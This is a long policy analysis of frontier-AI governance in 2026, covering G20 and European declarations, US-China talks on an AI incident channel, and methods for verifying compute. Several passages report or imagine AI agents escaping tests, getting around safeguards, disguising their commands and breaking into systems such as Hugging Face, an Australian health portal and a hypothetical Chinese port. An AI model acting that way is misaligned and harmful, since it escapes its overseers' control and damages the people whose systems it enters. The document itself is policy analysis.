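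Lutnick said that every G20 country had endorsed the principles, and Kratsios had told reporters the day before that China had signed. The text refers only to the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and does not list them. China and Russia had some reason to endorse the principles, which are non-binding, leave each government's laws alone and defend national sovereignty, something both countries have long wanted in technology policy. The EU could endorse them without repealing any of its AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said after the meeting that governments should still work together to prepare for risks such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models.

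All the governments could therefore give their support without committing to much, much as they had in New Delhi. Stan argues that agreed wording matters anyway, because governments will cite it when they act at home. That is plausible, but a regulator could cite the exceptions in the Carolina Principles as easily as the rules.

American interest in the G20 also depends on which country is hosting. The United States boycotted the previous summit, in South Africa, over Trump's widely discredited claim that the host government persecutes its white minority, and the leaders who attended adopted a text on climate despite American objections, according to Reuters' *G20 Adopts Climate Resolution Over Objection of Boycotting US*. A year later, the United States hosted the summit and announced unanimous agreement on its own guidelines.

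As of 6 December 2026, G20 leaders were due to formally adopt the principles at their summit in Miami later that month. No separate session on technology was expected.

### Declarations without an American signature

Less than three weeks after Chapel Hill, other governments asked for almost the opposite. On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short appeal, which the office of Finland's president published. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real systems. They made three requests:

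1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has the expertise to judge the technology.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

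The third request revives an idea that disappeared from the AI summits after Seoul, where ministers promised to work on shared thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The official list at the launch had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries include Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the Dutch government's version the next day listed 21 countries but still omitted France, Britain, Japan, India, China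 and the United States.

Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI at the UN the day after the launch, but countries could sign the call without siding against him. The signatories Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye belong to the G20, whose ministers had just backed the Carolina Principles, and Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June. Governments seem willing to support whatever helps them in each forum, particularly when the texts are not binding.

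This one doesn't bind them either. It creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no test compulsory (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Some of the signatories are also cautious about how far they would go. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI. But when reporters asked his AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and $150 million for Bengio's research (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

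The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objected to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said the EU and the United States could act immediately by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. Enforcement would be faster, but it would do less for Kenya or Moldova, which have little power over an American developer, and it depends on the US government being willing to prosecute its own leading companies.

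France made its own attempt on 9 November, when Macron met about 50 people in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting and the Finnish and Norwegian call as groundwork. Only six countries signed it: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* and other reports list the same six.

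This declaration included companies, unlike the Finnish and Norwegian call. Ten signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public repository, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

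The repository would be new and useful, because readers can't easily compare two companies' test results. But the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the declaration has no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. The White House's September request about British testers showed that OpenAI and Anthropic may not be entirely free to keep the promise on outside evaluation.

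Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the discussion in November, but the United States did not sign. He was much more senior than the adviser Washington had sent to Geneva in July. The administration evidently takes part in some meetings that others organize, but it has been much readier to sign texts that it wrote or that match its own positions.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, also took part in the Paris meeting, but Britain did not sign there or join the Finnish and Norwegian call. He prefers to work through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. In September he said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China would let it act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister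 and planned to assure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the AI agreement he wanted with other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls the proposed agreement a "Manchester Compact", after the city where G20 leaders will meet in November 2027. Its four principles are that humans stay in control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and countries make the most of the benefits.

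The Greek site Enikos, summarizing a Politico analysis, describes a British government caught between the AI companies' warnings and an American administration that resists international regulation. Few people in London know what form the compact would take. Officials plan to raise the four principles privately in Miami, where Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump, and probably won't do anything substantial in public. One of Burnham's Labour MPs called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted.

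Some officials have a two-stage plan in which governments would first agree on technical standards and later reach a formal agreement on regulation. Many of the standards are already under discussion, and AI companies could largely police their own compliance. The United States, China or both would probably resist the formal agreement. Andrew Strait, who worked at Britain's AI Security Institute until August, thinks even full technical standards would take years.

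The timing is also a problem. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. But according to Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa and one of the two envoys for the Bletchley summit, the G20's negotiators will only begin at meetings this winter and in March to settle what the leaders might sign.

Avoiding the two earlier declarations may have helped Burnham keep Trump's goodwill, though Britain hasn't given that as its reason. But it means he has to find wording that the United States, China and Russia will all accept, which might have to be as mild as the G20's latest technology text. One official expected something closer to a coalition of the willing, in which the countries that agree go ahead without the others. Britain would then end up with a text much like the Finnish and Norwegian one, a year later, unless it could bring in countries that Finland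 and Norway couldn't.

### Do so many forums help?

From September through November 2026, governments worked on the Carolina Principles, the Finnish and Norwegian call, a Security Council meeting, the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact. This work takes up a lot of officials' time and is hardest on small ministries. Kenya, for instance, went to the AI summits, attended the G7 as a partner, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. While its few specialists are negotiating a new text, they can't test models or write rules at home.

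Having many forums also makes it easy for governments to choose the least demanding one. A government can endorse the Carolina Principles, decline the Paris Call and still describe itself as cooperating on AI. Companies can also describe themselves as cooperating by signing a new promise to allow outside testing before anyone has checked whether they kept the last one.

However, a forum can stall for reasons unrelated to AI. The G20 summit in South Africa went ahead without the United States, and the UN dialogue's mandate could lapse in 2027. If all the work on AI took place in one forum, a dispute over Ukraine or climate could stop it. Having several forums also lets different groups move at different speeds. Finland and Norway published a demand for mandatory testing, which no G20 text could have contained, without waiting for the United States or China.

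Having several forums provides a backup only when they don't all fail for the same reason. It protects well against an uninterested host or an expired mandate, but much less against an American refusal to share models or information, which would affect every forum because most of the leading developers are American. The experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarized thought that US engagement would improve any forum's chances, and doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

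One of those experts suggested that the UN should coordinate existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra, instead of creating new ones. Existing bodies already divide the work to some extent. The OECD collects companies' reports, the network of institutes works on testing methods, and the UN panel gathers evidence for countries that have no institute. The Paris Call built its common evaluations on the network's existing work, which is a better use of a new forum than starting over. The political declarations overlap far more than this work does. Companies promised outside scrutiny of their models at Seoul and again in Paris, and Burnham's third principle would call for it again.

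## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

The United States and China matter most to an agreement on frontier AI because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. A limit that both governments accepted would cover most frontier models. If only one accepted it, its companies could argue that their rivals were free to carry on, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

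The two governments also have a reason to talk that most summit participants lack. Each has cyber forces and nuclear weapons, and each might mistake an accident with the other's AI for an attack.

The United States and China have both taken part in the AI summits, and China endorsed the declarations from Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. But no summit text creates a bilateral arrangement between them, and the Paris statement applies only to civilian uses of AI. The two countries have held direct talks alongside the summits, and these have also covered military uses.

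### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

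In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The understanding was clear because it concerned a single, easily identified decision, but it came with no means of verification, and neither government had seemed likely to give that decision to a machine.

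### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing meeting is better known for leading to a Board of Trade that negotiates tariff cuts. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September meetings between them produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks. The specific arrangements came in September.

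The first session on AI took place before the leaders had formally created a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, held it in New York during a round of trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. "First" applies only to that mechanism, since the two countries had already held talks in Geneva two years earlier.

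Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and ended on 25 September. That night the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry announced both the next day, but called the technology AI.

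The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that each government wrote its own account of the summit and that these accounts can differ even on simple points.

Trump was willing to exchange warnings with China, but not technology. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterward, he ruled out slowing down or sharing more with China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

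### Shenzhen and the reported military understanding

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have overlapped with the work of the AI safety institutes. Exchanging test methods is much easier than exchanging models, and Trump had already ruled out anything that would let China see inside American systems.

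Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account mentions no agreement on military AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US-funded broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Bessent had been on the trip and his account is compatible with Xi's public remarks, so the leaders may well have said something like it. But the details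 come only from Bessent's interview, and Xi had already made the same general remark about human control in September.

Bessent's own wording also varied. In the same interview he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover far more than major operations. An air defense system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break that rule, but probably not one limited to major operations. A person can also be involved in a decision without having much control over it, for example by approving a long list of targets in a few minutes.

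Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is much broader and much less precise than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons.

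### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel operate?

The United States and China have met once for the dialogue, if the September session in New York counts. Some reports described the November talks as the first, but the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry both called them the "next" exchange.

It's unclear whether the November session took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as 27 November and said the two sides had been discussing the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. By 6 December, there seems to have been no public report that the two sides had held, postponed or canceled it. They may have met quietly, or they may count the meeting in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said the dialogue would advance, as the session.

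Neither government has announced that the incident channel is operating, named the offices at each end or published any rules for it.

| Arrangement | When agreed | Where it is recorded | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons decisions | November 2024 | White House account of the Lima meeting | No means of verification |
| AI dialogue | September 2026 | Statements by both governments | One session in September; no public report of the November one |
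| Incident channel | September 2026 | Statements by both governments | No announcement that it operates |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | September 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry statement | No announcement of a signing |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | November 2026 | Bessent's interview | No published terms |

The slow progress on the military memorandum is a poor sign for the AI incident channel, which would start with less agreement about its purpose. American and Chinese officers already meet regularly, and a working group on crisis communications met for two days in Washington in early November. Even so, differing views within the US administration have slowed the memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

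### How an incident channel would work

Suppose AI agents built by an American company escape from a test and get into the control systems of a Chinese port. Engineers in China see an intrusion coming from American servers. They don't know whether it is an accident, a crime or the start of an attack, and they may have only hours to decide how to respond.

The two governments would first need to agree on which kinds of incidents to report. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as threats the talks could cover, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident might also include a stolen model or a market crash, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

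A broad definition of "incident" would bring existing disputes into the channel. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. If a "stolen model" counted as an incident, American officials could use the channel for those complaints, and their Chinese counterparts might stop answering. The definition would probably work better if it started with AI systems that break into the other country's important networks or escape their developer's control.

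A fast channel between governments would be of little use without an equally fast one between each government and its developers, because a company will usually know about an incident before its government does. OpenAI has said it has no written rule requiring it to report incidents, and the reports California requires within 15 days go to the state, not to the federal government.

It is also unclear who should answer. Bessent and He, who lead the dialogue, are economic officials, and neither runs his country's cyber defenses. In the United States, several agencies share responsibility for frontier AI. Guo Shan of Hutong Research said China sees infighting in Washington and doesn't "really know who they can talk to", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

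The caller could say that the agents came from a test, that nobody ordered the intrusion, and that the company is shutting them down, but a government that had ordered an attack could say the same. The researcher Christopher LaRoche similarly wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it's unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The caller would therefore have to add something the other side could check, such as the internet addresses the agents are using and when they will stop. If the traffic then stops on schedule, the explanation becomes more believable. Even an honest caller could get the details wrong, though, because the government might be relying on misleading company records. Agents can disguise their commands, as some did in the Hugging Face breach.

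In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese account linked to state media said the November talks should settle common grades of risk and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government doesn't report one. Failure to report is the hardest of these to address, because a government that receives no report can't easily tell whether there was an incident to report.

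### Why each side might stay silent

A warning can reveal the sender's capabilities. If American officials explain how the agents got into the port, they also reveal what an unreleased model can do. If Chinese officials call first, they reveal that they detected the intrusion and how quickly. Either side might also worry that the other would use the information to exploit the same weakness.

The two countries have different political reasons not to disclose an AI incident. China might expect Washington to use any admission that a Chinese model had escaped to justify more chip restrictions. An American company could face lawsuits and Senate hearings, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, and might want its lawyers to see the facts before any foreign government does. Intelligence agencies in both countries would have a further reason to stay silent if the incident was really one of their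 own operations.

A working phone line doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The refusal was a way to show anger, and an AI incident could produce the same response.

The channel can still be useful despite these problems. Both governments have a strong interest in avoiding a war over an accident, and the worse the incident, the more likely that interest is to outweigh embarrassment. They are therefore more likely to use the channel to warn of an unintended attack than to share early news of a dangerous ability discovered in a laboratory. Regular test calls and small reports would help officials get used to the channel before they need it.

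### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting such chips in data centers in third countries. CNA reported that the new rule took effect on the day of the meeting and requires licenses to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

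The controls affect the companies that a safety agreement would need to cover. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and the restrictions could delay it into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power.

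Bessent says the military understanding has nothing to do with competition. In principle he is right, since rivals can agree to keep humans in charge of their weapons without helping each other build better models. But each government suspects the other of trying to slow it down. Trump said in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". On 1 December China's commerce ministry called the limits on remote computing an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. A government with that suspicion can see even a sensible proposal to test models longer before release as a trick.

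Neither side called off the talks that week. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the meeting and even met Trump at the airport. Trump had put off tougher chip limits, saying you don't want to "insult China just before you get there". Both governments seem able to keep the AI talks separate from the chip dispute while their leaders want them to.

### What private talks offer and whom they leave out

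The argument for private talks is that they have got the US government to discuss subjects it refuses to discuss at summits. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, but that same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, CNA reported. Two governments can also discuss their own weaknesses in private, which they would be unlikely to do in front of ninety delegations.

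Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes him freer to approve talks with China on AI risk, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right, a major advance by a Chinese developer might end the talks when the two governments most need them.

The case against relying on these talks is that they depend on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more confrontational relationship once the new Congress meets in January. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد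 على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

The record since 2024 is somewhat more encouraging. Biden and Trump disagreed about nearly everything in AI policy, yet both governments talked to China about AI risk and reported an understanding about keeping humans in control of weapons. Interest in talks has thus survived one change of president, although the format has changed. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing sees the September emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That will require named officials and regular sessions, and so far the AI dialogue has publicly produced few of either.

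Other countries have no place in the arrangement, even though they are exposed to the same accidents. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent broke into its health data portal in June. Malaysia and Brazil have no say in the chip rule that affects their data centers. China says it wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, and the state-linked account called for more countries to be heard, but the channel the two governments agreed to in September includes only them.

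## What international coordination on frontier AI can achieve

International coordination on frontier AI could produce anything from a shared report to an agency that sends inspectors into data centers. Some of the easier results already exist, and a few work without US participation. Limits on what companies may build would need both the United States and China to take part, and would need ways to check compliance that engineers have only started to test.

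### From a shared report to inspectors

| Result | Trust it needs | What someone has to verify | Need for the US government | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Little | The published evidence | Low, if American researchers take part | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Some, because a report can reveal a weakness | Whether an incident happened and whether anyone hid one | High for incidents at American companies | Partly: public databases and some domestic rules |
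| Common test methods | Little | That two teams get the same result from the same model | Useful but not essential | Yes, at an early stage |
| Mutual recognition of tests | A lot, in another country's testers | The testers' competence and access | High, since most leading models are American | Apparently not for frontier models |
| Agreed capability thresholds | Some, and much more if crossing one has consequences | How close each model is | High | No |
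| Binding limits | A lot, unless verification is strong | What companies train and run, including in secret | Essential, along with China | No |
| Agency with inspectors | Less between rivals, but a lot in the agency | The same, with access to the sites | Essential, along with China | Not for AI |

The order is rough. Common test methods may well be easier than incident reporting, because nobody has to admit that anything went wrong.

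Scientific assessment survives political disputes fairly well. The US government left the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, but the UN's scientific panel has two American and two Chinese members serving in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

The OECD and MIT keep databases of AI incidents, but these can't include incidents that companies and governments don't disclose. The incident channel between the US and China would cover some of those if it operates.

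The AI safety institutes have run joint exercises on test methods without China. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy started its own initiative and asked organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. If the two efforts stay separate, evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

Under mutual recognition, Japan, for example, would accept a British test of a model instead of repeating it. The United States and the EU already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. For AI, Japan would need to know that the British had tested the version on sale and had enough access to find its flaws. The White House's September request about British testers suggests that Washington is far from accepting British results.

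Governments have never agreed on a capability threshold, and researchers don't agree on numbers either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set a strict limit on the computation a developer may use to train a model, and these limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. All four use computation as a stand-in for a model's ability to help make a weapon because computation is easier to measure.

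Signing an agreement is not enough to make its limits binding. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated security agreements with companies applies three legal tests to a one-page accord that Trump signed with the heads of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. An agreement must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord describes what the companies "should" do, so nobody could show that a company had broken it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights and democracy and sets no limit on what models can do.

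### How much computing power an agreement would cover

Suppose governments agree that outsiders must test every very large model before release, and each government enforces this in data centers on its own territory. The UN panel's figures for 2025 give a rough idea of how much the agreement would cover. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, 75% was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere.

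| Who joins | Share of computing power covered |
|---|---|
| The United States and China alone | 90% |
| Every country except China | 85% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% |
| Every country except those two | 10% |

An agreement without the United States would therefore cover at most a quarter, and only if China and every other country joined and enforced it. The 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call for a new institution include neither the United States nor China, so they together account for no more than the remaining tenth.

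Even that tenth may exaggerate their control, because the figures show where the machines are, not who runs them. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations around the world use for AI, according to the ITU. A host country can regulate a data center on its soil, but the company that runs it may be able to move the work elsewhere.

The United States looks less dominant when measured by the number of models it produces than by its computing power. The United Nations panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. An agreement without the United States could therefore cover up to 45% of notable models, and one without either country about 12%. But not every notable model is a frontier model, so computing power is probably a better guide to who could build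 the next frontier model.

Neither one measures risk. An agreement that covered 85% of computing power would not prevent a serious accident involving the other 15%, and a country with no large data centers could still do a lot to protect its own hospitals and power grid.

### Influence through markets, chips and purchasing

Countries without much computing power may still have something that developers want, most usefully access to their customers. The EU's rules apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe, and a company may find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe.

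Rules that apply when a product goes on sale can't do much about models that companies don't sell. METR studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic had not released the models behind that acceleration. An accident with such a model could still cross borders, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

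Chip supply looks like stronger leverage. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and each has at least 80% of its market, according to the UN panel. Only three companies, two of them South Korean, make the fast memory that AI chips need. In theory, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could block sales to any country that stayed out of a safety agreement.

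The US allies that supply chips and chipmaking equipment are very unlikely to impose an embargo on the United States. Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for their defense, ASML's machines contain American parts, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips. The allies would also lose some of their most valuable exports, while data centers already built would keep running. The chip supply chain therefore gives them little leverage over Washington, although they and Washington can use it to put pressure on China.

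Governments also buy AI for schools, ministries and hospitals, and could ask for independent test results before buying. A group of countries with the same requirement might well get them, because a test report is a small burden on a developer. They could not expect a company to give up a major model for a public contract. And a buyer that depends on a product can't easily stop using it, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned when the US government cut off their access in June.

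Open-weight models would protect a country from losing access, since anyone with a copy can keep running it. But a country that chooses them for independence gives up some control over safety. The United Nations panel rates their developers' ability to prevent misuse as "almost none", because users can retrain the models and remove the safeguards.

Mathias Risse, a Harvard philosopher, warns that a commitment to rights without technological power leads to "principled regulation of systems the regulator does not build and cannot fully steer" (Risse). The middle powers are roughly in this position. They can influence how companies sell and use AI in their countries but have much less say over what the companies train.

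### How inspectors could check what AI chips are doing

Rivals need less trust if they can check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a country has accurately described the AI work it declares, and that it is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers.

Counting chips is the simplest step. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier, so that inspectors visiting a data center can check whether the right ones are there. They can also compare the electricity the site uses with what its declared chips should need. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, so if a site that declares 10,000 draws 15 megawatts, inspectors have reason to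 ask what is using the other 5.

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using this method to enforce American export controls, and describes it as new for that purpose but possible with existing technology. The paper also presents export controls as a way to test tools that a wider agreement might need later. This approach is practical because it gives the US government its own reason to pay for those tools.

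Finding out what the chips compute is much harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do it:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a protected record of what they run.
- Devices on the cables between chips could record the data they exchange.
- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much work the chips did, while inspectors repeated part of the declared work on machines that both sides trust and compared the results.
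- Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies could reveal what the equipment missed.

The last of these is ready now, but nobody knows how well it would work against a government that chose loyal staff and threatened anyone who talked. The technical methods could eventually give firmer evidence. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect determined cheats to get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until substantial further research is done.

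Engineers have started that research. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, describes its own pilot, which repeats computations from a rack of Nvidia chips to check them. Amodo builds these systems, so it has an interest in sounding hopeful, and a rack is tiny compared with a frontier data center. Another company, Lucid Computing, has let a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish the results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world, but so far it is a schematic design.

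*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are still in research and development. They include on-chip meters that count computation, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

### Hidden data centers and exposed secrets

Even perfect monitoring of declared sites would miss secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, think verification would fail there first. Satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips because it needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

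In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their cutoff rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the sites in this test weren't disguised. They say inspectors could not rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government had disguised.

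Sales records help somewhat in tracing AI chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Smaller sites will also matter more over time, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

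Inspections create a political problem too, because they can expose secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Both proposed numbers of inspections were political rather than engineering judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Better AI analysis could make that judgment harder by letting inspectors infer more from whatever they see.

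Daley suggests a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring, without limiting what either could build. He thinks both might accept it if neither expects a small lead to last. But if Washington believes its lead is decisive, it would see advance warning as mainly helping China.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, set out ways to turn general goals into claims that someone can check. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Each government has less reason to suspect that verification equipment is the other side's spying device if its own engineers help design it.

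### Comparisons with nuclear inspectors and the ozone treaty

People who want a new AI institution often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Another model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

| Point of comparison | IAEA | Montreal Protocol | Frontier AI |
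|---|---|---|---|
| What to control | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh | About a hundred industrial chemicals | Chips, which inspectors can count, and models, which people can copy |
| Suppliers | Few plants can make weapons material | A small number of chemical companies at first | Very few chip suppliers |
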